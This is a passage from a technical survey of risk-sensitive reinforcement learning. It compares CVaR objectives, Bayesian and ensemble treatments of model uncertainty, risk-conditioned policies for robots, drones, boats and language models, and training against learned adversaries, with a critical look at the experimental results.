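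The epistemic deduction does not guarantee that the estimate is low enough. Wang and Zhou show that the random error in the estimate shrinks with 1/√n, as the deduction does, so the two stay in proportion. For a single decision at α = 0.1, the cautious estimate would still be too high about 4% of the time.

Epistemic caution can also keep an agent from collecting the data that would make the caution unnecessary. An agent that chooses X because of its doubts about Y never finds out what Y returns. A single trial of Y would settle the question, at worst earning 90 less than X's average, with a 90% chance of revealing a policy worth 10 more in every later episode. Wang and Zhou therefore have the agent estimate the CVaR from a small random sample of models, and the randomness leads it to try different actions.

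### One budget for both risks

An agent can take future learning into account by planning in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, where the state includes everything the agent has observed so far and hence its current beliefs about the model. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* optimises the pooled objective, the CVaR of the return in such an MDP. In its example, an automated taxi starts the day without knowing how busy each road is. The taxi learns about traffic as it drives, but it can never predict the traffic lights. Heavy traffic and unlucky lights together may make a journey terrible, so the taxi has to guard against both.

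The paper extends the budgeted adversary to this setting. The adversary multiplies the probability of each model by a factor δ and the probability of each transition within that model by a factor ξ. On every trajectory, these factors must satisfy

δ × ξ₁ × ξ₂ × … × ξ_H ≤ 1/α,

where H is the number of steps. At α = 0.1 the adversary has a budget of 10. Against Y it spends all of this on making the worse model certain, which lowers the mean to 10. Against X, changing the model would achieve nothing, so it doubles the probability of the bad outcome and the mean falls to 0. If a disaster requires both a bad model and bad luck, each with probability 0.1, the adversary can raise its overall probability from 0.01 to 0.1, however it divides the budget between the two.

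A betting game shows why the agent should not plan with the average model. The agent can bet in each of six rounds, but it doesn't know its probability of winning. It believes this probability is 10/11 on average but could be much lower. If the probability were exactly 10/11, the agent would lose all six rounds about once in 1.8 million games, but under its actual beliefs this happens about once in 54 games, because an agent with bad odds has them in every round.

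At α = 0.03, a planner that used the average probability had a CVaR of 0, while the paper's method kept nearly all its money and had a CVaR of 9.98. This caution lowered the method's mean to 10, compared with 59 for a planner that maximised the mean. At α = 0.2, the paper's method and the average-model planner had similar CVaRs, 20.1 and 19.3, with standard errors of about 1.

The advantage was clearer in a driving task where the agent did not know the travel times on four types of road. At α = 0.2, the method had a CVaR of 27.8, against 20.4 for the average-model planner and 21.5 for the planner that maximised the mean. Better policies may exist, because the method has the same flaw as other decompositions by risk level.

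### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that must learn from recorded data cannot try new actions to resolve its uncertainty. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) proposes a method, 1R2R, that uses a single risk measure to make the agent avoid both gambles and situations that the data do not cover. The method trains several neural networks on the data to predict the next state. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement indicates epistemic uncertainty.

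At every simulated step, the program draws a set of possible next states from the combined predictions of all the networks. With CVaR, it keeps only the fraction α with the lowest estimated values and picks one of those. A standard actor-critic algorithm then trains the policy on a mix of these simulated transitions and real ones.

This procedure draws from the average model at every step, the approach that failed in the betting game. However, 1R2R uses nested CVaR, so its adversary can change the probabilities by the full allowed amount at every step. At α = 0.1, that adversary could raise the probability of losing from 1/11 to 10/11 in every round.

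Rigter and colleagues calculate the effect of the two risks together for normally distributed predictions. Suppose chance gives the next state a standard deviation of σ_A, and the networks' average predictions differ with a standard deviation of σ_E. If the value changes by K for each unit of change in the state, CVaR lowers the estimated value by

|K| × k(α) × √(σ_A² + σ_E²).

With K = 1, α = 0.1, σ_A = 3 and σ_E = 4, the deduction is 8.8. If more data eliminated the disagreement, the deduction would fall to 5.3, and further data would not reduce it.

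The formula also has a weakness that the paper does not discuss. A disagreement of σ_E = 1 adds 1.75 to an action's penalty when no chance is involved (σ_A = 0), but only about 0.3 when σ_A = 3. The penalty therefore does less to keep the agent close to its data in noisy situations.

The researchers removed each part of the method in turn on two tasks with random outcomes: exchanging currency before a deadline and choosing drug doses for simulated HIV patients. Each cell gives CVaR at 0.1, then the mean.

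| Version | Currency exchange | HIV treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method, with CVaR | 64.0; 78.8 | 53.9; 73.5 |
| Several networks, no risk aversion | 31.4; 99.7 | 41.2; 56.7 |
| One network, with risk aversion | 61.3; 80.1 | 47.3; 64.3 |

For currency exchange, almost all the benefit came from guarding against chance, since a single network did nearly as well as several. On the HIV task, results for the incomplete versions varied so much between training runs that the ranking is uncertain. On standard robot tasks without randomness, removing either part often made training unstable.

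The method did poorly on some mixtures of mediocre and expert data. For a walking robot subject to strong random pushes, its CVaR was 10.8, compared with 60.2 for a risk-neutral method that stays close to the recorded behaviour. The researchers also chose α and other settings by testing policies in the real environment, which someone with only a fixed dataset could not do.

### A separate setting for each risk

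The pooled objective has one α for both risks, so an owner cannot be very cautious about the model and only slightly cautious about chance. Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply one risk measure inside another. For returns and CVaR, their Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a of CVaR_{α₂} over M of CVaR_{α₁}[ r + γV(s′) | M ].

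The inner level α₁ controls caution about chance, and the outer level α₂ controls caution about the model. Setting α₁ = 1 gives Wang and Zhou's objective. The corresponding adversary has a budget of 1/α₁ for chance and another of 1/α₂ for the model, and it cannot transfer budget between them.

The learning algorithm repeatedly acts, updates its beliefs and plans. To plan, it samples models from its beliefs, calculates the inner CVaR in each, and takes the outer CVaR of the results. When the required accuracy is high, the number of observations sufficient to guarantee a near-optimal policy is proportional to 1/(α₁²α₂²), so halving either α₁ or α₂ quadruples it.

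A coin game shows how the two levels differ. The agent sees how many of ten coins landed heads and can bet one dollar that the next toss of all ten will show more heads, or fewer. Each coin lands heads with probability 0.6. An agent that knows this and maximises its mean return declines to bet only when it sees six heads. If it instead uses α₁ = 0.5, it also declines at five and seven. At five heads, a bet on more heads wins 63% of the time, but the average over the worst half of outcomes is a loss of 47 cents. More data would not change this decision, because the agent already knows the probability of heads.

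By contrast, changing the outer measure from the mean to CVaR at α₂ = 0.6 did not noticeably change the final policy, because by then the agent had learned the probabilities. In tests with different coins, however, agents trained with the outer CVaR had lower worst-case costs than those trained with the outer mean, though all the methods gave similar results when the coins changed a lot.

In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026) separate the two risks without requiring prior beliefs. They consider every model that explains the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one, and plan for the worst of these. One setting determines how well a model has to fit, and α determines caution about chance. For example, if a cell on a map has produced no crashes in k visits, a crash rate q is plausible as long as (1 − q)^k is above some cut-off. With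 a cut-off of 0.05, rates up to 26% are plausible after 10 visits, but only up to 3% after 100.

In a test of this, a simulated car had to plan a route from recorded data. A short route crossed three hazardous cells and ended in a crash on about 27% of drives, but it had a higher mean return than a safe detour. An agent that applied CVaR to the observed crash rates took the short route as long as the data contained no crash. If the three cells are equally dangerous, three visits to each have about a 39% chance of producing no crash. A second agent, which also considered other plausible crash rates, never crashed, however few visits the data contained. Once the data were sufficient to reveal the danger, both agents took the detour.

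### When the beliefs are wrong

A risk measure over models protects an agent only against models it considers possible. If the designers had given Y's bad model a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, Y's epistemic CVaR at α = 0.1 would be 109. The agent would prefer Y to X, and would earn 10 in every episode if the bad model were true.

Learning does not always correct such a mistake, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. Rajeswaran and colleagues drew candidate simulators from the initial distribution and found that adapting to the target was fast and reliable unless the true parameters were very improbable under that distribution. When they tested a distant target, they drew candidates evenly from the whole range instead. They also trained a hopper on simulators that all had the same torso mass but differed in friction, damping and inertia. The policy still worked across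 a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when mass had varied in training.

Ensembles of networks can fail in a similar way. Networks trained on the same data may make the same wrong prediction, which leaves σ_E close to zero where the agent most needs to be careful. Löhr and colleagues found signs of this in image classifiers. As they increasingly corrupted pictures of blood cells, accuracy fell sharply, but the uncertainty estimates from several existing methods, including ensembles, barely increased. Their own method compares each new picture with the training pictures, and its uncertainty grew as accuracy fell, though it still depends on the network's internal features to judge which pictures are similar.

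Caution about the model can also cost money when it proves unnecessary. Han and colleagues used their algorithm to hedge two stock index options over a year of real prices. With the mean as the inner measure, the version with an outer CVaR lost 401 yuan on one option and 190 on the other, while the version with an outer mean lost 96 and 99. Two price histories are too few to show which is better in general.

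Wang and Zhou's result that epistemic caution fades with data assumes that the data come from the environment where the agent will act. If a robot's joints wear out, a model based on thousands of old observations becomes wrong, but the epistemic deduction remains tiny. An agent that also applies CVaR to chance keeps some protection, because its budget of 1/α does not shrink with more observations.

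## Can one policy be made more or less cautious after training?

Most of the agents described so far have a fixed level of caution, chosen before training. But a delivery robot that is careful enough for a crowded lobby might never get through a narrow passage with the same setting. Training a separate policy for every situation would require a lot of computation. A risk-conditioned policy instead takes the risk level α as an input along with the state. Training uses episodes at many values of α, so an operator can later change the robot's caution without retraining.

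The critic takes α as an input too, because a critic trained for one level of caution estimates returns inaccurately at another.

### One navigation policy for many levels

*Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, by Choi, Dance and colleagues, extends DSAC by giving the risk parameter α to both the actor and the critic. For each training episode, the program draws α uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeps it fixed. The actor network condenses the robot's observations so far into 128 numbers. A small extra network turns α into another 128 numbers, and the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so α can strengthen or weaken each feature. The critic combines its inputs with α and the quantile fraction in the same way. When the program trains on old transitions, it can keep the α from the original episode or draw a new one. Drawing a new one led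 to fewer collisions.

Choi and colleagues had each agent drive a wheeled robot through a series of waypoints. After 5,000 simulated episodes, they tested each agent on 500 episodes in new environments. The robot had either a narrow sensor, covering about 86 degrees in front, or a sparse one, with a reading every 20 degrees. The table gives average collisions per episode, then average reward.

| Agent | Narrow sensor | Sparse sensor |
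| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared policy, α = 0.25 | 0.67; 404 | 0.19; 488 |
| Shared policy, α = 0.5 | 0.59; 451 | 0.29; 512 |
| Shared policy, α = 0.75 | 0.81; 452 | 0.42; 508 |
| Shared policy, α = 1 | 1.15; 459 | 0.55; 505 |
| Separate DSAC policy, α = 0.25 | 1.05; 432 | 0.76; 417 |
| Separate DSAC policy, α = 0.75 | 0.72; 300 | 0.63; 515 |
| SAC (risk-neutral) | 1.76; 477 | 1.62; 492 |

The shared policy had fewer collisions than the separate policies in three of the four comparisons at matching α levels. But the separate policies are a weak baseline. The one trained at α = 0.25 collided more often than the one trained at α = 0.75 with each sensor, possibly because of differences between single training runs. The comparison with SAC also overstates the benefit of caution. Even at α = 1, where the shared policy is risk-neutral like SAC, it had about a third fewer collisions than SAC with the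 narrow sensor and two thirds fewer with the sparse one.

A real robot then drove a 53.7-metre office course once in each direction. The shared policy took 221 seconds in total at both α = 0.25 and α = 0.75, with no collisions at the lower setting and one at the higher. The separate policies took 269 and 218 seconds with no collisions, and SAC took 226 seconds with five. Because the separate policies differed by 51 seconds and the shared policy took the same time at both settings, sharing a network may blur the differences between levels, but two runs per setting are too few to be sure.

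### A robot that can refuse

Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, gave the four-legged robot ANYmal a similar control. They used Wang's distortion, which also allows risk-seeking settings that give extra weight to good outcomes. The operator's command includes both the risk setting and the walking speed, and they drew both at random during training.

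On a simulated obstacle course, the robot walked slowly with the cautious setting and descended steep stairs safely every time, but it did not try to climb a 55-centimetre barrier. With the risk-seeking setting, it usually got over the barrier but fell on most of its attempts at the stairs.

The researchers then commanded the real robot to climb two steps of different heights. The table gives the number of attempts with each result. (The paper's text swaps the totals for the two steps, but its percentages fit only eight attempts at the lower step and seven at the higher.)

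| Setting | 27 cm: refused | 27 cm: failed | 27 cm: climbed | 41 cm: refused | 41 cm: failed | 41 cm: climbed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The number of refusals changed with the setting as expected, but the number of failures did not follow the expected pattern. On the higher step, which the robot never managed to climb, caution prevented six failures. On the lower step, the risk-seeking robot failed least, probably because a forceful attempt was more likely to succeed than a tentative one.

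### Letting a signal set α

An operator cannot adjust α several times a second, so several methods choose it automatically.

Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, use novelty as the signal. Their method, ARA, has a fixed network with random weights and a second network that learns to copy its output in the states the agent visits. The copying error u is small in familiar states and large in unfamiliar ones. After scaling u by its running average, ARA sets

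α = exp(−u).

A state of average novelty therefore gets an α of about 0.37, and one 2.3 times as novel gets 0.1.

To show that no fixed value of α works everywhere, Schubert and colleagues tested different values in a small grid world where wind can turn the agent towards lava. The best value was 0.5 in a strong south wind, 0.1 in a north wind and 0.9 in an east wind, with no obvious pattern. Chance alone could explain these differences, because each value had only 100 test episodes in each wind. In the north wind, failure rates ranged from 22% to 33%, a gap of 11 percentage points. If ten values all had a true failure rate of 27%, the best and worst results would typically differ by about 14 points.

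Their tests on simulated walking robots are better evidence. The robots' mass and friction varied by up to 20% between episodes. The best fixed level was α = 0.25 for a four-legged robot and 0.75 for a one-legged hopper. ARA's final return was at least 14% higher than that of any fixed level on the four-legged robot, and about equal to that of the best fixed level on the hopper.

ARA uses novelty as an indirect sign of danger, so it sets α near 1 at a cliff edge that is familiar. In an unfamiliar state, it relies more on the tail of the critic's predictions, which may be unreliable there. If the critic wrongly predicts a single certain return, lowering α has no effect.

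*Adaptive Risk-Tendency* (Liu, van Kampen and de Croon, 2022) introduces ART-IQN, which adjusts a tiny drone's caution using the spread of bad outcomes. It measures this spread as the average squared distance between the median return and the quantiles below it, which is 2,000 for FAST, the risky delivery route from the earlier examples, and 0 for SLOW, the safe one. The drone becomes more cautious when the spread increases from one step to the next. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (Shi, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of predicted returns to switch a walking robot's policy.

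The survey *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) reports that ART-IQN succeeded more often than policies with fixed risk levels. Later comparisons on the same drone task don't support a clear advantage. In *DRL-ORA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) ran 500 tests at each of three obstacle densities. ART-IQN succeeded in 84%, 73% and 54% of the tests, while a risk-neutral IQN succeeded in 88%, 74% and 52%.

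DRL-ORA adjusts α in response to epistemic uncertainty, which it measures by how much several trained networks disagree about an action's value. For each state and action, it searches, with a little randomness, for the α at which the CVaR of the networks' estimates has changed least over time. Each α can therefore change at every step of training. The rule favours values of α that give a stable CVaR, and these are not necessarily safe.

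| Method, 12 obstacles | Reached the target | Collided | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IQN, α = 0.5 | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| IQN, α = 1 | 52% | 25% | 23% |
| ART-IQN | 54% | 25% | 21% |
| DRL-ORA | 64% | 28% | 8% |

DRL-ORA reached the target most often, mainly because it left fewer flights unfinished. Its collision rate was slightly higher than the risk-neutral agent's at all three densities, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

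A critic trained with one α per episode predicts returns on the assumption that α will stay the same, and changing α during an episode violates that assumption. These signals also do not change α in the way static CVaR requires. In Gagne and Dayan's gamble, reaching the bad state uses up the adversary's budget, so the agent's risk level should rise from 0.1 to 1, but a signal based on danger would lower it. Such methods therefore do not optimise the CVaR of the whole episode, though they may still be useful when danger suggests that the model is wrong.

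### Treating the quantile weights as uncertain

*Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives every predicted quantile its own weight. Early in training, the agent draws new random weights for each decision, so it tries actions that suit many attitudes to risk. The weights gradually become equal, which makes the learned behaviour risk-neutral.

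At deployment, the agent treats the right weights for its 64 return quantiles as unknown. It scores each action by the lowest weighted average of those quantiles, over all weights whose KL divergence from equal weights is at most ρ. This score is the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) described earlier, with ρ = log(1/α). Zhang and colleagues used validation scenarios to choose ρ = 0.005 for a simulated boat, so the method still has a fixed risk setting. This setting corresponds to an EVaR level of α = 0.995. For normally distributed returns, it lowers an action's score by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so the resulting agent is almost risk-neutral.

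The boat had to avoid obstacles and whirlpools that it could not see. These are the success rates on 150 layouts at the hardest level:

| Rule at deployment | Ordinary IQN | Preference-augmented training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 17.3% | 8.7% |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 43.3% | 82.7% |
| CVaR, α = 0.75 | 67.3% | 81.3% |
| Mean, α = 1 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| α set by distance to obstacles | 74.0% | 80.0% |
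| α set by ART-IQN's signal | 65.3% | 72.0% |
| Uncertain weights | Not tested | 86.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the new training method. Using uncertain weights instead of the mean added four percentage points, or six layouts out of 150. On the drone task, it made almost no difference (84.3% success against 84.0%). For the boat, ART-IQN's signal did worse than the plain mean in both columns.

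The collapse at α = 0.25 fits the earlier warning about choosing α only after training, since both critics had learned the returns of a neutral or nearly neutral agent. *Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, McConnell and Englot, 2023) had reported a milder version of this problem. With α fixed at 0.25, the boat succeeded in 87% of episodes in one set of tests and 60% in another, and it left the permitted area in 11% and 29%, respectively. Among the paper's IQN agents, the one that lowered α only when it detected obstacles had the highest success rate.

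### Is every setting optimal?

A risk-conditioned policy should ideally be optimal for whichever α the operator selects. Godbout and Durand proved that one policy cannot always achieve this if it sees only the state and the running risk level. Their theorem does not rule out a policy that receives the level chosen at the start, because it can act differently for each starting level even when the running levels are the same. The more immediate problem for the navigation and walking policies is that they apply a fixed distortion at every step, which may optimise neither static nor nested CVaR. A policy for static CVaR may also need to know how much of its target return remains.

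These problems disappear when an episode consists of a single decision, and the measured loss from sharing one policy is tiny. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat a model's whole response as one action. They trained a shared policy at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested it at the levels in between. The table gives the policy's CVaR on a harmlessness score, where higher is better.

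| Test level α | Shared policy | Policy trained at that level | Policy trained at α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 8.54 | 8.58 | 8.48 |
| 0.4 | 8.71 | 8.73 | 8.68 |
| 0.6 | 9.08 | 9.10 | 9.06 |
| 0.8 | 9.19 | 9.21 | 9.14 |

The shared policy lost at most 0.04, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.2 between training runs. But the most cautious policy was nearly as good at every level (last column), so this task hardly needs an adjustable one. Adjustment mattered more when the model had to write positive film reviews. At α = 0.8, the shared policy scored 0.90 on that task, while the policy trained at α = 0.1 scored 0.79.

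Liu and colleagues also prove a bound for untrained levels. If the shared policy is within ε of the best possible CVaR at every trained level, and neighbouring levels are at most h apart, it is within

ε + 2Lh

of the best at every level between them. The constant L limits how quickly CVaR can change with α. The bound doesn't cover levels outside the trained range. Schneider and colleagues found that their robot stayed stable there and became even more cautious or bold, but Wang's distortion has no end points, whereas α must stay between 0 and 1. For CVaR, the doubtful region is close to 0. If training draws α evenly, only one episode in twenty has a level below 0.05.

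Equal steps in α can also have very unequal effects. Lowering α from 1 to 0.9 reduces FAST's CVaR from 90 to 88.9, but lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces it from 50 to 0. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels*, prove that the change is at most

U × |1/α₁ − 1/α₂|,

if no outcome is further than U from zero. A control marked with the adversary's budget, 1/α, would therefore be more predictable. Drawing the budget evenly during training would also give the policy more practice at cautious levels.

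Even a perfect policy doesn't always change steadily with α. Suppose policy A returns 10 or 100 with equal probability, and policy B returns 0 in a fifth of episodes and 50 in the rest. A has the higher CVaR when α is below 0.25 or above 0.7, and B has the higher CVaR in between. If an operator gradually lowered α, the agent would switch from A to B and back to A. So a steady fall in collisions, like the one with the navigation robot's sparse sensor, doesn't prove that each setting is optimal. A better test is to measure CVaR at several levels under every setting and check that each setting has the highest CVaR at its own level.

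### Who should control the setting?

Schneider and colleagues suggest that an operator or a route planner could set how cautious the robot is. An amateur could drive it in the cautious mode, and an expert could select a bolder one for a difficult obstacle. The operator has to recognize when caution is keeping the robot from moving, because in front of the higher step, the cautious robot often stood still despite the command to walk forward.

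*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* uses a bandit algorithm to choose among several separately trained policies. The algorithm tries them and increasingly picks those that might earn the highest reward. No policy was best in all eight altered simulations. For example, the most cautious policy (α = 0.05) did best with delayed commands and random pushes, while ordinary PPO did best on a slope.

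On a real robot, the bandit settled on the policy with the highest reward within two minutes on flat ground and on a ramp. On artificial grass with soft cones hidden underneath, it did not choose the policy trained at α = 0.05, which completed 85% of its trials without falling but received less reward per second. The completion rate was 60% at α = 0.25 and 55% for PPO. Choosing α by average reward can thus undo the caution α was meant to provide, and the paper acknowledges this limitation. An owner who cares about falls should cap α or give the algorithm a signal that counts them.

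A lower limit is needed too, given what happened to the boats at α = 0.25. Within those limits, automatic control is easier to justify if α changes slowly. Wang and colleagues study a learner that makes a series of separate decisions while both the costs and α change. They add up how much worse its CVaR is than that of the best decision in each round. With enough samples, the total over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to

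T^(2/3) × (V_α + V_f)^(1/3),

where V_α is the total movement in α and V_f is the total change in the costs. If both totals stay fixed, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If α jumps by a constant amount every round, the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. The result assumes convex costs and decisions that don't affect later states, so it does not cover a walking robot.

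## How does a risk objective compare with training against a learned adversary?

CVaR can be described as optimizing against an adversary, but most of the methods above never train one. Minimax training does, using a second agent that learns to make the first one fail. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version, RARL, which models a simulator's errors as missing forces. For example, if a real floor has more friction than the simulated one, an extra force acts on the robot's feet. An adversary that pushes the simulated robot can reproduce the effects of many such errors. Unlike with EPOpt, designers therefore don't have to list every physical parameter that might be wrong.

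At each step of an episode, the agent and the adversary both see the state and choose an action, and the simulator computes the next state using both actions. The agent receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r. Training improves the agent for a number of updates while the adversary's policy stays fixed, then fixes the agent and improves the adversary. This cycle repeats up to 500 times.

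Designers decide where the adversary may push and how hard. On the one-legged hopper it pushes the foot, on a two-legged walker both feet, and on HalfCheetah the torso as well. The adversary can learn subtle attacks. When a cart balancing a pole is already moving fast, the adversary pushes the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart has to speed up further to keep the pole upright. Pushing the other way would do less harm, because the cart could slow down.

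Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per robot with RARL and 50 with TRPO alone. When tested without any disturbance, the RARL policies had the higher average return on all four walking and swimming robots. The best policies from each method were closer. RARL's best scored higher on HalfCheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and Walker2d (5,854 against 5,418), and slightly lower on Hopper and Swimmer. As in the CPPO experiments, ordinary training must often have stopped short of the highest achievable return.

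RARL's policies also kept more of their return when the researchers changed the robots' mass or the friction of the ground. They did better against a new adversary trained to attack the finished policy, although that test closely resembles RARL's own training.

### A force limit is not a risk level

Pinto and colleagues present RARL as a way to optimise CVaR. The adversary steers episodes into the low-return tail, and they expect a stronger adversary to correspond to a lower α. *ACReL* calls this link informal, because no particular force corresponds to a particular α.

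The delivery robot shows how the two limits differ. If an adversary can push the robot on the short cut, and any push above a certain force gets it stuck, the result depends on the adversary's force limit. With a limit below that force, FAST's mean return stays at 90. With a limit above it, the adversary gets the robot stuck on every trip and the mean falls to 0. The mean also falls to 0 on the safer short cut, where failures normally happen once in a million trips. A force limit restricts how violent a disturbance can be but doesn't account for its probability, so RARL can be over-conservative in the same way as a worst-case objective.

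The adversary can also use its full force at every step, much as nested CVaR renews its risk budget at every step. A designer has to set a limit on this force that is high enough for the training to have an effect without making the agent overly cautious.

### When the adversary wins too easily

An agent learns little from an adversary it can never beat. Pinto and colleagues warn that training becomes unstable when the adversary can apply very large forces, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from completing its task. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sampled states from 50,000 training steps of a simulated walker learning to run under RARL. In many of these states, the walker's torso was low and tilted and its speed was close to zero. Once the walker is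 falling, almost any action leads to the same poor result, so the data contain little information about how to run.

An overpowering adversary can cause a problem similar to blindness to success, in which a CVaR objective discards the agent's good episodes. Raising α brings those episodes back into training. The problem can be harder to fix with an adversary because the agent may have no good episodes to learn from.

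The adversary can also learn faster than the agent, since knocking a robot over is easier than keeping it upright. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes this imbalance as a source of overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. To address this, it scores the players by the ratio of the accumulated cost to the accumulated squared size of the disturbances, so the adversary gains only if it does a lot of damage with little force. This ratio is close to the amplification that H-infinity control limits.

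Wu and colleagues identify a further problem in methods that, like DSAC, use the lower of two critics' estimates. Using the lower estimate already makes these methods pessimistic, and attacks add to that pessimism by making the critics disagree more.

### An adversary with exactly the CVaR budget

*ACReL* uses the budgeted adversary of Chow and colleagues instead of forces, and trains it as a neural network. At each step, the agent acts, and then the adversary sees the probabilities of the possible next states and its remaining budget η. It chooses a multiplier δ for each probability, none above η. The program then draws the next state and updates the budget to η/δ, as before.

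A network's raw output may break the budget, so the program corrects it. It first rescales the multipliers to make the new probabilities add up to 1. If the largest multiplier δ* is still above η, it replaces each δ with

1 + (δ − 1)(η − 1)/(δ* − 1).

With a budget of 2 and a largest multiplier of 5, this moves every multiplier three quarters of the way to 1, so 5 becomes 2 and 0 becomes 0.75.

An ε-equilibrium is a pair of policies at which neither player's guaranteed result is more than ε worse than its result at an exact equilibrium. The main theorem is that the agent's policy in such a pair has a CVaR within ε of the best possible at α = 1/η. This follows because the agent's return against its worst adversary is its CVaR, by the proposition of Chow and colleagues, and the value of the exact equilibrium is the highest CVaR that any policy can reach.

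The theorem assumes that transitions are random and that the program can read and change them, which in practice means using a simulator. It also assumes that both networks can represent the optimal players and that an exact equilibrium exists with the right value. The agent's policy can depend only on the current state, although the best CVaR policy may need more information than that.

Hau and colleagues' first example, with α = 0.5, shows that this last condition can fail. In s₁, the agent can play safe or gamble, and we can add a dummy first step that lets the adversary control how often episodes reach s₁. If the agent commits to one action first, the best return it can guarantee is 0, by playing safe. If the adversary commits first, the agent can always get at least 4. These two values would be equal at an equilibrium, so there is no equilibrium in deterministic policies.

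If the agent may choose at random, an equilibrium exists but its policy is wrong. The agent gambles with probability 0.1. The adversary raises the probability of s₁ to 0.6 and spends the rest of its budget on making the gamble fail. Neither player can gain by changing, and the game's value is 4. But the agent's true CVaR is

(0.02 × (−50) + 0.45 × 0 + 0.03 × 10)/0.5 = −1.4,

which is worse than the 0 it would get by always playing safe. As before, the adversary cannot touch the agent's own coin toss. This matters in practice because ACReL trains random policies with PPO.

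For deterministic policies, the guarantee doesn't require an equilibrium. If a policy's return against its worst adversary is within ε of the highest such return, its CVaR is within ε of the best. The agent therefore has to move first, and the adversary responds. ACReL's training roughly follows this order, with two adversary updates before each agent update. The example shows that the order matters in general, although the paper offers a proof that either player could move first. That proof assumes convex rewards and transitions, and in its lemma the return is convex in the agent's policy and concave in the adversary's, the reverse of what this game requires.

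The experiments used a small grid where the shortest route to a goal ran beside lava, and a tenth of the agent's moves were random. Budgets of 1, 25 and 100 gave α = 1, 0.04 and 0.01. Agents trained with larger budgets kept further from the lava, as did IQN agents trained on CVaR. At α = 0.04, ACReL's routes were closer than the IQN agents' to the optimum computed with Chow and colleagues' planning method. That method can return the wrong policy, so being closer to its result may not mean ACReL's routes were better.

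ACReL's training was more reliable. In 4 of its 30 runs the agent ended up standing by a wall until time ran out, compared with 14 of 30 for IQN and 7 of 30 when IQN trained for twice as long. These counts exclude agents that learned to walk straight into the lava, which ends the step penalties early. Each ACReL run took about three hours and each IQN run about one. Nobody has shown that ACReL works on a large task. Even on this grid, early attempts failed when the adversary received the full list of next-state probabilities, so the researchers gave it only the probabilities of the four moves.

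Other methods approximate a CVaR adversary without a second policy. In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) train a diffusion model, which generates whole trajectories by gradually removing noise, then steer it towards low returns and train the agent on the results. They cannot sample exactly from the worst fraction α, so they weight trajectories by exp(−c × return) for some constant c. The entropic adversary uses the same exponential tilt, whereas CVaR uses a sharp cut-off. If the weights stay within CVaR's cap of 1/α, the trajectories' average return is at least the CVaR, so the agent trains against a somewhat milder adversary than α implies. Foffano and colleagues report better returns than earlier robust methods when they changed the simulator's physics.

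*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trains a group of n adversaries and optimizes the agent's average return against the worst k. If all n adversaries are equally likely, this average is the CVaR over adversaries at α = k/n. The method held up better under disturbance than an earlier one that averaged over the whole group.

### Combining an adversary with other kinds of caution

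*Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) combines a learned adversary with a measure of risk. Its method, RARARL, trains ten value estimates that share most of one network and uses the variance among them to measure an action's risk. The agent scores each action by subtracting 0.1 times this variance from the action's estimated value, while the adversary adds the same term.

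The experiment uses a simulated racing car. The agent controls the car for ten steps, then the adversary takes over for one. The adversary joins only after the first 550,000 training steps, because the agent could not earn any reward when the adversary was there from the start. The table gives the average crash penalty per episode, where values nearer zero are better.

| Training | No disturbance | Random actions | Trained adversary |
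| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several estimates, no disturbance | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Random actions and risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Adversary and risk term | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Against a trained adversary, the risk term alone barely helped (−2.1 to −2.0), while training with an adversary helped much more (−2.5 to −1.0). Combining the two worked far better than either alone. These figures are averages of best results with no measure of spread, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

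Despite its name, the risk term measures disagreement between estimates, which is epistemic uncertainty, so an action with a well-known 10% chance of a crash could score as safe. At test time the agent picks the action with the highest average value, regardless of the variance. The term therefore affects which experiences the two players collect during training, but not how cautiously the trained agent chooses its actions.

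Wu and colleagues' method, RACER, discourages the adversary from attacking a robot that is already in trouble. The adversary's reward is

−(r + R(s)),

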